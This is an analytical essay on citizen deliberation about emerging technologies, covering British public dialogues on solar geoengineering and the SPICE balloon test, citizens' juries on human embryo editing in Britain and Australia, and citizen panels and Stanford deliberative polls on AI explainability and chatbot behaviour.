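Participants in the synthetic biology dialogue were wary of releasing microbes that nobody could take back. Solar geoengineering raises a similar worry about the whole atmosphere. The term covers proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting a small share of sunlight back into space. The best known is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft or balloons would spread tiny reflective particles high above the weather. Other proposals would spray sea salt into low clouds to brighten them, put mirrors in space, or make roofs whiter. None of these removes carbon dioxide, so temperatures would rise fast if people suddenly stopped using them while the gas was still in the air.

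People can't experience a deliberately cooled planet in advance, but volcanic eruptions give some idea of what it would be like. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines lowered the world's average temperature by about half a degree, but only for a year or two. *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026) describes a research team that is asking people who live below Philippine volcanoes how eruptions affect their weather and lives.

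Researchers would learn little about the climate from a small trial. Suppose a limited deployment cooled the planet by 0.05°C. The average temperature typically varies by 0.1°C from year to year for natural reasons, so even if nothing else changed, researchers would need about 60 years of records from before the start and 60 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A cooling of 0.5°C would be detectable within a year or two, but a trial that large would affect the whole world.

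### *Experiment Earth?* and the balloon test

The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), which funds environmental science in Britain, ran the first large public dialogue on geoengineering in 2010. According to Ipsos' *Experiment Earth?*, 85 members of the public took part, in three groups that each met twice. They discussed four ways to reflect sunlight and five ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air, such as planting forests. Participants gave more support to removing carbon, partly because reflecting sunlight leaves the cause of the warming in place.

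*Experiment Earth?* (Corner, Parkhill and Pidgeon, 2011), a review of the dialogue of the same name, criticised how the organisers had framed the subject. *Crafting a public for geoengineering* (Bellamy and Lezaun, 2015) summarises the review's main criticisms. Facilitators had often asked people to imagine a climate emergency, which makes almost any research look acceptable. They had also introduced biochar, a kind of charcoal that stores carbon in soil, as a "natural process", and then reported that people preferred natural processes.

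Two of the reviewers soon ran a dialogue of their own. The publicly funded project Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) was studying whether a balloon could hold up a 20-kilometre pipe for pumping particles into the stratosphere. The researchers wanted to test a one-kilometre version, spraying only fresh water, mainly to see how the pipe and balloon moved in the wind. The test posed almost no physical danger, but campaigners told the responsible minister that it would distract from cutting emissions. The research councils withheld the money until a panel had checked the plan against five criteria, one of which covered the views of the public and interest groups.

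*Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) reports on discussions among 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham, who met for a day and a half. Recruiters mentioned climate change but not geoengineering, and the organisers avoided talking about emergencies, natural processes and costs. Participants still brought up naturalness themselves, so the organisers of the 2010 dialogue had probably amplified an existing concern.

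Almost all the participants were willing to let the balloon test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere. They wanted the test to be safe, the researchers to be open about it, and governments to start work on international rules. Parkhill and Pidgeon (2011), in *Public Engagement on Geoengineering Research*, list the participants' questions, which included whether the balloon could catch fire like the Hindenburg airship and how far results at one kilometre would apply at twenty. One participant in Nottingham raised a reasonable objection that had nothing to do with the risks of spraying water in the test. This participant thought the researchers should find out whether the particles worked before paying for a pipe to deliver them.

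The panel accepted that the team had consulted the public, but asked it to talk to interest groups as well. The project cancelled the test in June 2012, mainly because of trouble over a patent application for the pipe. Patents had hardly come up in the workshops, although several participants had said without prompting that they distrusted commercial involvement.

### The dialogue of 2025

By 2025 NERC was paying £10.5 million for four projects studying solar geoengineering with computer models and historical data. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another public funder, had a £56.8 million programme that also included small outdoor experiments. NERC commissioned a new dialogue with support from Sciencewise, and Hopkins Van Mil's *Solar radiation modification* (2026) reports the results. In September and October 2025, 52 people from across the United Kingdom spent more than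 17 hours on the subject and heard from 19 specialists.

Most participants had never heard of solar geoengineering, and some thought it sounded like science fiction. Two believed that aircraft were already secretly doing it. During the dialogue, most came to see it as a serious area of research, though some also became more worried about the risks.

| Dialogue | Participants | View of research and tests | View of deployment |
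|---|---|---|---|
| *Experiment Earth?*, 2010 | 85 | Conditional support for research | Less support for reflecting sunlight than for removing carbon |
| SPICE workshops, 2011 | 32 | Almost all would allow the balloon test | Very few comfortable with stratospheric particles |
| NERC dialogue, 2025 | 52 | Strong support for modelling; divided over outdoor experiments | A last resort for many; unacceptable to a few |

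The pattern has lasted fifteen years, and it appeared both when organisers talked about emergencies and when they avoided the subject. This is fairly good evidence that similar panels agree and that their verdict does not merely follow the briefing, which are the fourth and fifth tests of a considered judgment. Hopkins Van Mil also cites research in 22 countries that found a similar reluctant acceptance. But the British dialogues were not fully independent. Nick Pidgeon, who led the SPICE workshops, and Hugh Hunt, an engineer from the SPICE project, both sat on the group that oversaw the 2025 dialogue.

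Modelling is also easy to support because a computer model can't change anyone's rainfall, as one participant in Chester pointed out. NERC was already funding this research, so the dialogue could affect how the work was done but hardly whether it began. Participants divided on the harder question of outdoor experiments. Some wanted to know what models had left out, while others doubted that any country had the right to test something that could affect the rest of the world. Hopkins Van Mil gives no numbers for either side, only words such as "some" and "a few". It recommends a separate dialogue on outdoor experiments because this one did not explore them in depth.

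Participants' understanding was uneven. They asked good questions about acid rain, crops and what would happen if the spraying stopped. But some worried about a lack of vitamin D, although most proposals would dim sunlight by only one or two percent. One participant wondered why nobody was whitening roofs if it would make "such a big difference". Whitening roofs would barely change the planet's temperature, because they cover so little of its surface. The preference for gentle, natural-sounding methods may therefore rest partly on overestimating what they could achieve.

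### Six principles and one disagreement

Participants drew up principles for research at four separate meetings, and the organisers merged them into one list:

- Do no harm to people or the environment.
- Do not distract from reducing greenhouse gas emissions.
- Coordinate research globally, with a voice for every country and an international body to oversee it.
- Inform the public and involve them in decisions.
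- Put the public good and future generations first.
- Be transparent, honest and accountable.

A seventh proposal would have barred private companies from doing research for profit. Its supporters thought companies would cut corners and distort the science. Opponents replied that a ban was unrealistic and would keep out people who could do good work. They also said that governments and philanthropists have agendas too, and that companies should follow the same strict rules as universities. The organisers left this proposal off the list because views on it differed so much.

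The proposal that failed was the only one that would have clearly forbidden anything. Almost anyone can agree to be transparent or to avoid harm, including people who disagree about every actual experiment. Some participants noticed this problem with "do no harm" and asked whether it meant no risk or a small risk, and whether people should also count the risk of letting the planet warm. The principles usefully record what people cared about, but they don't settle which research should go ahead.

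### What a condition allows

A conditional verdict can mean very different things, depending on the condition.

| Kind of condition | Example | What it allows now | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of one step | The SPICE balloon test | That test only | Safety and openness during the test |
| Moratorium | No full-scale testing before international governance exists | Modelling and perhaps small experiments | A working system of governance |
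| Monitoring | Regular reviews; a fund to compensate countries for harm | The work itself, under supervision | Continued checks for as long as the work lasts |
| Condition that may never be met | Worldwide agreement; a full understanding of all risks | No deployment | Possibly nothing |

People commit to the least when they approve only one step. The SPICE participants could support spraying water and still oppose spraying particles, and Pidgeon and colleagues warned readers not to take support for the water as support for the particles. They described the participants' view as "reluctant acceptance".

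How long a moratorium lasts depends on who can meet the conditions for ending it. The Australian panel of 1999 wanted no new releases of GM crops until the country had a regulator, which Australia could create by itself. No single government can set up global governance for the climate, so a moratorium that depends on it could last indefinitely, even if it is formally temporary.

Monitoring is useful only if people can act on what they find. The Danish panel wanted approvals for GM food to expire after seven years, so a regulator could have ended one by refusing to renew it. With stratospheric particles, stopping may itself be dangerous. If greenhouse gases have built up during the cooling, a regulator who discovers harm in the twentieth year has to choose between that harm and rapid warming. Participants in 2025 saw this and asked for an exit strategy. It is also hard to identify the cause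 of a harm. If a country floods after the spraying begins, nobody may be able to tell whether the particles caused the flood, and a compensation fund would then have little basis for deciding whether to pay.

Worldwide agreement is an improbable condition. Even if each of the 193 members of the United Nations were 99 percent likely to agree, and decided independently, the chance that all of them would agree would be only about 14 percent. Several participants wanted something less demanding that is at least possible, a body in which every country has an equal vote and none has a veto. The condition that all risks be fully understood before deployment can't be met, because some of the effects would appear only after deployment had begun.

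A condition also needs somebody who can enforce it. The SPICE panel's criteria mattered because the panel could recommend withholding the money, a power the 2025 participants lacked. Those participants wanted a governing body, preferably a global one, and the people living nearby to approve any outdoor experiment. Symes, who directs ARIA's programme, reported in April 2026 that one team was already working on sea ice in northern Canada and that no British sites had been confirmed. In Britain, local people will be able to help design experiments and request changes. An independent committee will examine each plan, and ARIA's chief executive will make the final decision. This is a serious process, but Symes mentions neither a local veto nor an international body.

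### Judgment, delay or polite refusal?

A participant who says "only if every country agrees" may have thought hard about the dangers of acting alone, or they may be putting off a decision or saying no in a way that sounds reasonable. Researchers have to ask further questions to find out which.

They could start by asking what the person would want if the condition were met. Someone who would still refuse, or who immediately adds another condition, was probably refusing all along. Only a few participants in 2025 rejected deployment under all circumstances, and many could imagine it as a last resort, so for most participants the conditions don't look like a simple refusal. But saying that deployment "might have to" happen in a crisis doesn't amount to choosing it.

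Researchers could also ask how likely people think it is that the condition will be met. Many participants in 2025 doubted that governments would ever cooperate on this scale. A person who insists on worldwide agreement but expects never to get it in practice opposes deployment, even if they have good reasons and would accept it if governments did agree. Similarly, in *Deliberative Mapping of options for tackling climate change*, Bellamy, Chilvers and Vaughan (2014) treat people's positions on solar geoengineering as conditions for acceptance, and argue that adding more social and ethical conditions makes it even less plausible that stratospheric particles could meet them all.

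Postponing a decision can be wise when waiting does little harm and brings new information. Modelling might show, for example, that the particles would disrupt the monsoon, and nobody would need to debate the ethics of using them. But waiting is harmful if the planet keeps warming, and some participants complained that years of modelling could leave the world worse off. Whether delay is wise depends on how much researchers can learn without deployment, and experts disagree about how much that is.

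The participants' conditions can also conflict. Many would accept deployment as a last resort, and many wanted global governance first. If temperatures reached a critical level in 2050 and 150 countries wanted to act while 43 objected, deployment would fit the last-resort condition but might not meet the demand for fairness to every country. Hopkins Van Mil does not report that anyone asked the participants about such a case. Without their answer, their verdict on deployment is incomplete, though it is still a considered judgment about what should happen now.

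### Does approving research make deployment likelier?

The campaigners who opposed SPICE thought the test would signal that Britain was preparing for geoengineering instead of cutting emissions. They weren't worried about the water pipe itself. Research can also create a group of scientists, companies and officials whose work depends on the next stage. Some participants in 2025 feared that research would lead to deployment "whether the harms are clear or not", as Hopkins Van Mil put it.

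Symes argues that avoiding research is also dangerous, since governments might then deploy the technology without evidence or proper public scrutiny. Both arguments can be right. Suppose that without research there is a 10 percent chance that someone deploys the technology, and a 50 percent chance that deployment ends in disaster. The overall risk of disaster is then 5 percent. If research doubles the chance of deployment but cuts the failure rate to 10 percent, the overall risk falls to 2 percent. If it cuts the failure rate only to 33 percent, the overall risk rises to almost 7 percent. The dispute is therefore about how much research would improve the decision, as well as whether it would make deployment more likely.

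British experience so far does not settle the matter. Participants accepted the SPICE test, but a patent dispute stopped it. Research has since grown to ARIA's 22 projects, and outdoor experiments have begun, though the British government still says it has no plans to deploy solar geoengineering. Either growing acceptance of research or growing alarm about the climate could explain this expansion.

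There is slightly more evidence on whether the prospect of geoengineering weakens people's wish to cut emissions. Bellamy and Lezaun report that the 2010 dialogue found no sign of this, and that earlier focus groups had suggested the prospect might even strengthen people's resolve. In 2025, most participants insisted that research must not distract from cutting emissions. This is reassuring about the participants, but they feared that fossil fuel companies and governments would use geoengineering as an excuse not to cut emissions, and a workshop with members of the public can't test that.

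### How organisers create the public they consult

Consulting the public about a technology may also make it seem more real. One researcher told Bellamy and Lezaun that by holding dialogues "we are also making the technology seem more likely". A ministry that asks the public about stratospheric particles has begun to treat them as an option, whatever the public answers.

Bellamy and Lezaun argue that organisers had unusual influence over this subject because there was hardly any public debate about it. The organisers selected people who knew nothing about geoengineering, taught them what it was, and then reported what "the public" thought. Lezaun had criticised the same preference for people without opinions in the GM Nation? debate.

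After 2010 the organisers tried to influence participants less. They called the proposals "ideas" rather than "technologies" and labelled pictures as artists' impressions. In focus groups in Durham, Newcastle and London, they introduced geoengineering only after 70 minutes of talk about weather and climate. In the SPICE workshops, when a participant asked a question, facilitators asked why they wanted to know before letting the visiting scientist answer. The scientist learned not to correct people who said carbon monoxide when they meant carbon dioxide.

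Some of these changes replaced one influence with another. The SPICE organisers rejected pictures in which carbon-capture machines looked like trees and used ones in which they looked like giant fans. The tree pictures may have been too flattering, but a bulky fan also affects how people feel. Holding back the scientist protected participants from an expert's opinions but made what they learned somewhat less accurate. Leaving a mistake uncorrected may be acceptable when someone confuses two gases and the point is clear anyway, but it is riskier when the mistake affects the verdict, as with white roofs.

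### Comparing geoengineering with other climate options

Organisers can also reduce their influence by giving people more options to choose from. In 2012 Bellamy and colleagues used a method called deliberative mapping with 13 citizens from Norfolk and 12 specialists. Both groups assessed seven options: voluntary low-carbon living, offshore wind, a new carbon market, biochar, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, stratospheric particles, and business as usual. Participants could add other options. They then chose criteria, scored each option against each criterion, and weighted the criteria.

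The weight given to each criterion can decide which option ranks first. Suppose someone gives stratospheric particles 80 out of 100 for effectiveness and 10 for their effect on the environment, and gives offshore wind 60 and 70. With equal weights, wind wins by 65 to 45. The particles rank first only if effectiveness counts for more than three-quarters of the total. A panel that considers only the particles might be impressed by the 80 and not notice how little weight it would have to give the environment to prefer them to wind.

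Citizens and specialists ranked the options similarly. Low-carbon living and offshore wind generally did best, and stratospheric particles and business as usual did worst. But the citizens thought the particles would probably cool the planet and objected mainly to the side effects and the lack of consent, whereas the specialists also doubted that the particles would work. Similar rankings are therefore not strong evidence of shared reasoning. Only two of the specialists met the citizens, so the citizens may not have heard the others' doubts in any detail.

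The comparison also has a weakness, because the citizens scored voluntary low-carbon living highest for effectiveness even though they doubted that many people would take it up. By 2026, according to Symes, current policies had put the world on course for at least 2.8°C of warming. People who support research on stratospheric particles mostly agree that cutting emissions is better, but want to know what to do if the cuts fall short. Organisers could ask the same panel first to compare all the options and then to say what they would accept if the best ones failed.

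Arizona State University and its partners used a similar comparison for carbon removal, which is easier to test than solar geoengineering because people can build one plant and observe its effects. *Carbon Dioxide Removal Technology Public Forums and Application to Governance Frameworks* (Borth, Hostetler and colleagues, 2026) describes one-day forums in Boston in September 2024 and near Vancouver in March 2025, with 113 participants in all. Each participant received two chips, and each table pooled its chips to buy options for a climate plan from a list of 16. The tables spent most on adapting to climate change and least on carbon removal. Their top concern about carbon removal was unknown effects. However, the rules required every table to buy at least one option of each type, so no table could leave out carbon removal.

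Participants said they were much more familiar with climate change and carbon removal afterwards, but their opinions of carbon removal did not change significantly. At the 2008 nanotechnology forum, by contrast, opposition to several uses grew. Opinions in Boston and Vancouver may have changed little partly because participants' ratings could not rise much further. Before the forum, their average answers on a seven-point scale already fell between "agree" and "strongly agree" on statements such as whether research on carbon removal is needed. It is also unclear how much participants learned, because they rated their own knowledge and did not take a quiz.

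The forums attracted an unusual group of people. Ninety-three percent were already alarmed or concerned about climate change, and most were liberal and had degrees. The organisers had planned six forums in politically different regions, but funding for four never came. The organisers therefore learned very little about whether a day of study would change the minds of people who doubt that climate change is a serious problem.

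## Citizens' juries on editing human embryos

The forums on carbon removal attracted mostly people who were already worried about climate change. In 2022 the organiser of the UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing deliberately recruited people with a personal connection to genetic conditions. All 21 members had such a condition or were closely related to someone who did. They knew much more about these conditions than most lay panelists would, but none had experienced embryo editing.

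Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos and using them to start a pregnancy. Later generations may inherit the change, unlike the changes gene therapy makes to a patient's blood or eye cells. In 2018 the world learned that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Three children were born, and He went to prison. Britain and most other countries ban such pregnancies. South Africa's health research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines but withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates raised concerns. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 began a wider consultation.

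Families can already use preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), in which a clinic creates embryos by IVF, tests them for an inherited condition and implants one without it. There is usually an unaffected embryo to implant. If both parents are healthy carriers of a recessive condition, each embryo has about a three in four chance of being free of the disease, so a couple with four embryos has only about a 1 in 250 chance that all of them are affected. But if both parents have the condition, normally every embryo will have it too. Editing would matter most to these couples and to those for whom PGD keeps failing.

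### Choosing jurors with a stake

The jury met for four days in September 2022 at the Wellcome Genome Campus near Cambridge. Wellcome Connecting Science, which runs public engagement there, paid for the jury. The organisation belongs to the same legal body as a large genome research institute. The project leader wanted to know whether patients were pushing for a change in the law, since they would probably be the first people offered editing, and perhaps the only ones.

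According to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022), the patient organisation Genetic Alliance UK advertised for jurors through its networks, and 95 eligible people applied. The organisers tried to match the patients who use genetic services rather than the whole population, so they aimed for three women to every man. They also gave extra places to people from ethnic minorities and people who had considered preimplantation genetic diagnosis. Three of the 24 people selected then fell ill. All three were Black British and had sickle cell disease or beta thalassaemia, two inherited blood disorders. Of the remaining 21, seven had a genetic condition, nine were parents of someone with one, and five were other close relatives.

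### What the jurors heard

Twelve speakers, including two experts who guided the jury, gave short talks without slides. The ethicist Mark Sheehan argued for acting now to relieve suffering. The bioethicist Jackie Leach Scully replied that society should do more to accommodate disabled people, and Esther Fox argued that editing threatens disabled people's identity. Sheehan came in person and answered questions, but Scully, who was in Australia, and Fox, who was avoiding Covid, appeared only on video. The jurors therefore could not directly question the two speakers who most clearly made disabled people's case against editing. They could only send questions through the organisers and get answers the next day.

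The organisers also told the jurors to assume that scientists would one day edit embryos with complete accuracy. This let the jurors concentrate on ethics, but it removed one of the strongest reasons for waiting. On the third morning, the facilitators presented a reorganised chart of the jurors' concerns, with the need to know that editing was safe in the "wider circumstances" column. The jurors drew their recommendations mainly from a different column. They asked for published safety data in one recommendation, but did not specify in any of them how safe editing would have to be. Their verdict is therefore about a perfected technology and does not support using the methods of 2022.

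### The question and the votes

The jury had to decide whether there were "any circumstances" in which a British government should consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious genetic conditions. This wording made it hard to say no, because someone who could imagine allowing it for a single fatal disease in fifty years' time should logically say yes. On the second day 16 jurors voted yes, two voted no and three did not know. Some then complained that the question was leading.

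The facilitators responded by replacing the yes-or-no vote with a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 meant that no government should ever consider a change.

| Score | Meaning given to jurors | Votes on day 3 | Votes on day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Government should be debating a change in the law now | 2 | 7 |
| 9 | Between 8 and 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | Government should consider a change, but only with strong guarantees | 9 | 4 |
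| 7 | Between 6 and 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | Uncertain, leaning towards yes | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Between 2 and 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Perhaps in future, but not now | 1 | 2 |

Wellcome Connecting Science announced the final result as 17 to 4 in favour. Two of the four were leaning towards yes, so 19 to 2 would have been just as fair. The independent evaluators, Curato, Parry and van Dijk, write in *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report* that all the jurors agreed. This is also defensible, because nobody chose 0 and a score of 2 still allows for some future circumstances. The question was not very informative for policy makers, because the same ballot could be reported as a majority or a unanimous verdict. The scale was a clear improvement.

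The average score rose from 7.4 to 8.2 between the two votes, while the scores of the two firmest doubters stayed near the bottom. Group polarisation could produce this pattern. Another possible explanation is that the jurors spent the time between the votes working on conditions, which may have reassured those who wanted strong guarantees. The votes were anonymous, so we can't tell who changed their score or ask them why.

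### Fifteen conditions and a minority

The jurors wanted editing to be free on the National Health Service and available only for conditions that met a clear public standard. They opposed editing for enhancement. Parents would need balanced information about life with a condition, and children would be able to see a record of why their parents had chosen editing. Insurers would not be allowed to discriminate against edited people. Most of the 15 recommendations had the support of 17 to 20 jurors. The one with the least support, from 15 jurors, was that clinics should offer editing only when there was no alternative.

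This agreement doesn't show that the doubters had changed their minds. The organisers asked everyone to complete a sentence about what must be in place if the government considered a change. An opponent of editing could sincerely help write such conditions, just as an opponent of a new road might ask for a lower speed limit on it.

Some jurors with low scores explained that society already treats disabled people badly and that editing could make this worse. They also thought the jury had too few people disabled from birth. Some jurors worried that debating which conditions to prevent might encourage people to think less of those who have them.

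The sharpest disagreement was between people living with a condition and parents whose child had died of one. The published votes aren't broken down by group, but only four jurors scored below 8, so at least three of the seven affected jurors must have been among the 17 supporters.

### The evaluators' findings

Curato and colleagues watched the sessions, interviewed speakers and gave the jurors daily questionnaires. Jurors generally found the process fair, and most felt they had enough information. They said they reconsidered their views mainly because of scientific evidence and each other's personal stories. Most of those with an opinion thought the jury had been asked the right question, but at most 13 of the 21 gave an opinion.

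The evaluators were more critical of how equally the jurors took part. Jurors from ethnic minorities raised unequal access to health care, but their tables discussed it little. One juror felt "silenced" after suggesting that equality should run through every recommendation. Facilitators noticed this and had two of the experts raise equality with the whole jury, which eventually agreed to treat it as a common principle. Some jurors also seemed more critical when speaking privately to a film crew than in the jury room, so the discussion may have sounded more harmonious than it was.

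The subject exhausted people who had lived with it. Jurors cried, and a few fell asleep at their tables. They were angriest on the third day, when they discussed what counts as a "serious" condition. Some facilitators wanted a break on the last day, but the organisers decided the jurors needed the time to finish their recommendations.

All this is useful evidence about fairness, but less so about the quality of the reasoning. The evaluators did not measure whether jurors' reasons matched their votes, which is what Niemeyer's index measures. They also did not examine the oversight group's work on the question and the choice of speakers, where a sponsor would have had the most influence. Curato was helping to lead a planned global assembly on the same subject and so had some interest in the format's success.

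### Australia's jury of the general public

In June 2021 an Australian jury of 23 people met in Canberra's Old Parliament House, where the panel on GM food had met in 1999. Nicol, Rudge and colleagues explain in *Genome editing* that they first mapped the range of public opinion on the subject, then chose jurors to reflect both that range and the population's demographics. They also surveyed 21 people who did not attend, which gave them the control group that the American nanotechnology forum lacked.

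| | Britain, 2022 | Australia, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors | 21 people with a genetic condition or a close relative who had one | 23 members of the public with varied views |
| Question | Should the government consider changing the law in any circumstances? | Under what conditions might human genome editing be acceptable? |
| Subject | Embryo editing for serious conditions | All human genome editing, including treatment of existing patients |
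| Accuracy | Assumed to be complete | Open to question |
| Verdict on heritable editing | 17 of 21 wanted the government to consider a change | Not until there is more research and public engagement |

The Australian majority was much more comfortable with treating existing patients than with making changes that descendants would inherit. The Australian Department of Health's *Is human gene editing good for our health?* describes the recommendation on heritable editing as a refusal for now. The jury's interim report, reprinted in the blog post *Genome Editing* (2021), seems more favourable because its first recommendation encourages research towards possible clinical use. Jurors had become more accepting over the four days, but they said they needed more time and more critical witnesses. The choice of speakers may therefore explain some of the shift.

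The two juries were meant to feed into a global citizens' assembly. Participedia's *Global Citizens' Assembly on Genome Editing* (2021) describes a plan for 24 to 100 people from around the world to deliberate for five days. The assembly had not met by July 2022, and no verdict seems to have appeared since.

### Did the choice of jurors change the verdict?

The two juries give little reason to conclude that affected people want editing sooner than the general public does, because there was only one jury of each kind and they differed in many other ways. For example, the Australians wanted more research partly to make sure that editing was safe, while the British jurors had to assume that it was. The verdicts are also compatible, since a person could want the government to start debating the law now and still refuse to allow any edited pregnancy until researchers had much better evidence.

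A 2017 Japanese survey gave the same questionnaire to 10,881 members of the public and 1,044 patients who said their illness was related to their genes (Uchiyama, Nagai and Muto, 2018, *Survey on the perception of germline genome editing among the general public*). Both groups generally accepted editing to prevent disease and worried about the risks. This is some evidence against a large difference between them, but the patients had been treated for common illnesses such as cancer and heart disease, and most had never heard of genome editing. Parents of a child with a rare fatal disorder might answer very differently, especially after four days of study.

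### The case for listening to those closest to the problem

People with genetic conditions know things about living with them that a general jury might get wrong. Arnold, Houtman and colleagues (2025), in *An exploration of the perspectives of Dutch adults experiencing a genetic condition*, cite research showing that people without a disability are bad at predicting what it is like to have one. Others tend to discount what disabled people say about their own lives. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this "epistemic injustice", a wrong done to someone as a source of knowledge. A jury without affected members could easily assume that every serious condition makes life miserable.

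The Dutch researchers interviewed or held focus groups with 38 affected people and relatives. One participant, who was happy to be alive, preferred editing to embryo selection because parents who had used selection would have had a different child. A healthy juror might never think of this argument. Many people would regard selection as milder because it changes nobody's genes, and the British jury's rule of trying PGD first fits that view. The participant's objection doesn't prove the rule wrong, and it would be much weaker if clinics had to edit several embryos and then choose between them.

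However, experience does not lead everyone to the same conclusion. Arnold and colleagues found that some people with a condition seemed more reluctant about editing than family members, partly because they compared themselves with others who were worse off. In Britain, a juror who was nearly 50 said they would gladly have lost their condition at 16 but would not give it up now, and that their answer might change again a week before surgery. It isn't obvious which of these answers should count.

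The people available to speak are also not typical of everyone affected. Those with the worst conditions may die in childhood or be unable to take part, so the adult patients who do take part tend to have less severe conditions. Including parents helps correct this, but parents describe someone else's life as well as their own grief. One British juror thought many disabled adults avoid medical organisations after years of unwelcome treatment, which leaves parents to dominate patient groups. If so, recruiting through those groups would have favoured parents over disabled adults.

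### A stake in the outcome and no experience of the remedy

The usual argument for a general jury is that its members have less to gain or lose. In the University of Canberra's *DNA altering technology*, the political theorist John Dryzek says citizens with no history of activism on an issue are good at weighing different values. Some of the British organisers later doubted that a jury suited people with so much at stake.

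The jurors' stake in the outcome is a weaker objection than it would be for a company selling the treatment, because their interests conflicted. Some hoped for healthy grandchildren, while others feared being valued less by society. Several also realised during the week that any change would come too late for their own families. The bigger problem is that a jury of patients can't speak for other people with a stake. Taxpayers would fund the treatment, and disabled people whose conditions are not genetic would live with any change in attitudes.

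The jurors' experience also covered only half of the comparison. They knew about pain, hospital visits and stigma, which helped them judge what editing might prevent, but not whether an edit would cause some other illness at 40 or how it feels to learn that your parents had your genes changed. On these points they knew no more than any other lay panel. Mali's cotton farmers were similarly limited, since they knew ordinary cotton but had never grown the engineered kind.

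Nobody can compare life before and after an edit made before birth, as a patient can with a new drug. Edited children could describe their lives once they grew up, but if the edit worked they would never have had the condition. Affected people are therefore the best judges of how bad a condition is, and should have the most influence over which conditions count as serious. They have no similar advantage in deciding how much risk to accept on behalf of descendants, and a general jury that had questioned them in person could decide that at least as well.

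## Citizen panels on artificial intelligence

In February 2019, two British juries, with 36 members in total, spent five days in Manchester and Coventry considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the decisions less accurate. The British jurors who later considered embryo editing did not have to weigh accuracy in this way, because they had to assume that scientists would one day make the technique completely accurate.

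### Accuracy or explanation?

The organisers chose 18 jurors for each city, matching them to the population by age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment and comfort with fully automated decisions (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). Both juries had the same facilitators, materials and presentations, so comparing their verdicts is a fairly direct test of whether similar panels reach similar conclusions.

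The jurors chose between three automated systems in each of four situations. System A was less accurate than a human expert, but anyone could trace its reasoning from start to finish. System B was as accurate as an expert, and people could see which factors it used but not how it used them. System C was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation. It used deep learning, in which a program finds its own patterns in large amounts of data.

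| Situation | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Predicting whether an offender will reoffend | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Many of the jurors who chose accuracy also valued explanations. In the kidney scenario, 13 jurors thought it at least fairly important for the patient to receive an explanation, and at least ten of them still voted for the system that gave none.

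The two juries voted similarly except on hiring. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose system B, while Manchester's votes split evenly, six for each system. Dividing these 36 voters into two groups at random would produce a difference this large on system B only about 2 percent of the time, so the make-up of the juries probably does not fully explain it. Jurors who talk for five days influence each other, and one persuasive person in Coventry might have caused the difference.

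The jurors treated medicine differently mainly because a more accurate system could save lives there, and because they thought patients had little use for an explanation. One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came up. Others had learned that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. But an explanation could help a rejected job applicant do better next time, and could help an offender in rehabilitation. Jurors also doubted that a job has a single best candidate, so they cared less about accuracy in hiring. They worried more about biased data in hiring and criminal justice, although some pointed out that human recruiters and police officers are biased too.

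The choice of witnesses may have influenced this difference. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supports stroke survivors. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be judged by them. A patient on a waiting list makes a strong case for accuracy, and a rejected job applicant might have made an equally strong one for explanations. It is hard to say whether a better balance of witnesses would have brought the jurors' votes on medicine and hiring closer together or further apart.

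The juries informed guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, which had helped pay for them, but their choice between three systems now looks dated. Van der Veer and colleagues already noted that a simple system is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, so people do not always have to choose between accuracy and explanation. Today's chatbots will also give a reason for almost any answer, though not necessarily the real one. The preference for accuracy may not depend on long study. A later survey, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, described much the same trade-off to people who had not deliberated, and they also put accuracy first.

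### The Stanford polls on chatbots

Later panels have focused less on how an AI system reaches a decision and more on how it should treat its users. The largest are deliberative polls that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run with AI companies. In October 2023 the lab and Meta brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a weekend of online discussion. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the participants' views on 38 proposals about chatbots. A control group of 1,108 other people answered the same surveys before and after the weekend but did not deliberate. The figures below are participants' percentages before and after deliberation, not adjusted for changes in the control group.

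| Share in favour, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots use past conversations even if the user isn't told | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Chatbots use them if the user is told and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Chatbots are as humanlike as possible if the user is told | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
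| Chatbots offer only friendly companionship, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Informed users may use chatbots in any way, including for romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |
| Users, informed or not, may interact with chatbots in any legal way | 65 → 64 | 50 → 47 | 50 → 48 | 46 → 42 |

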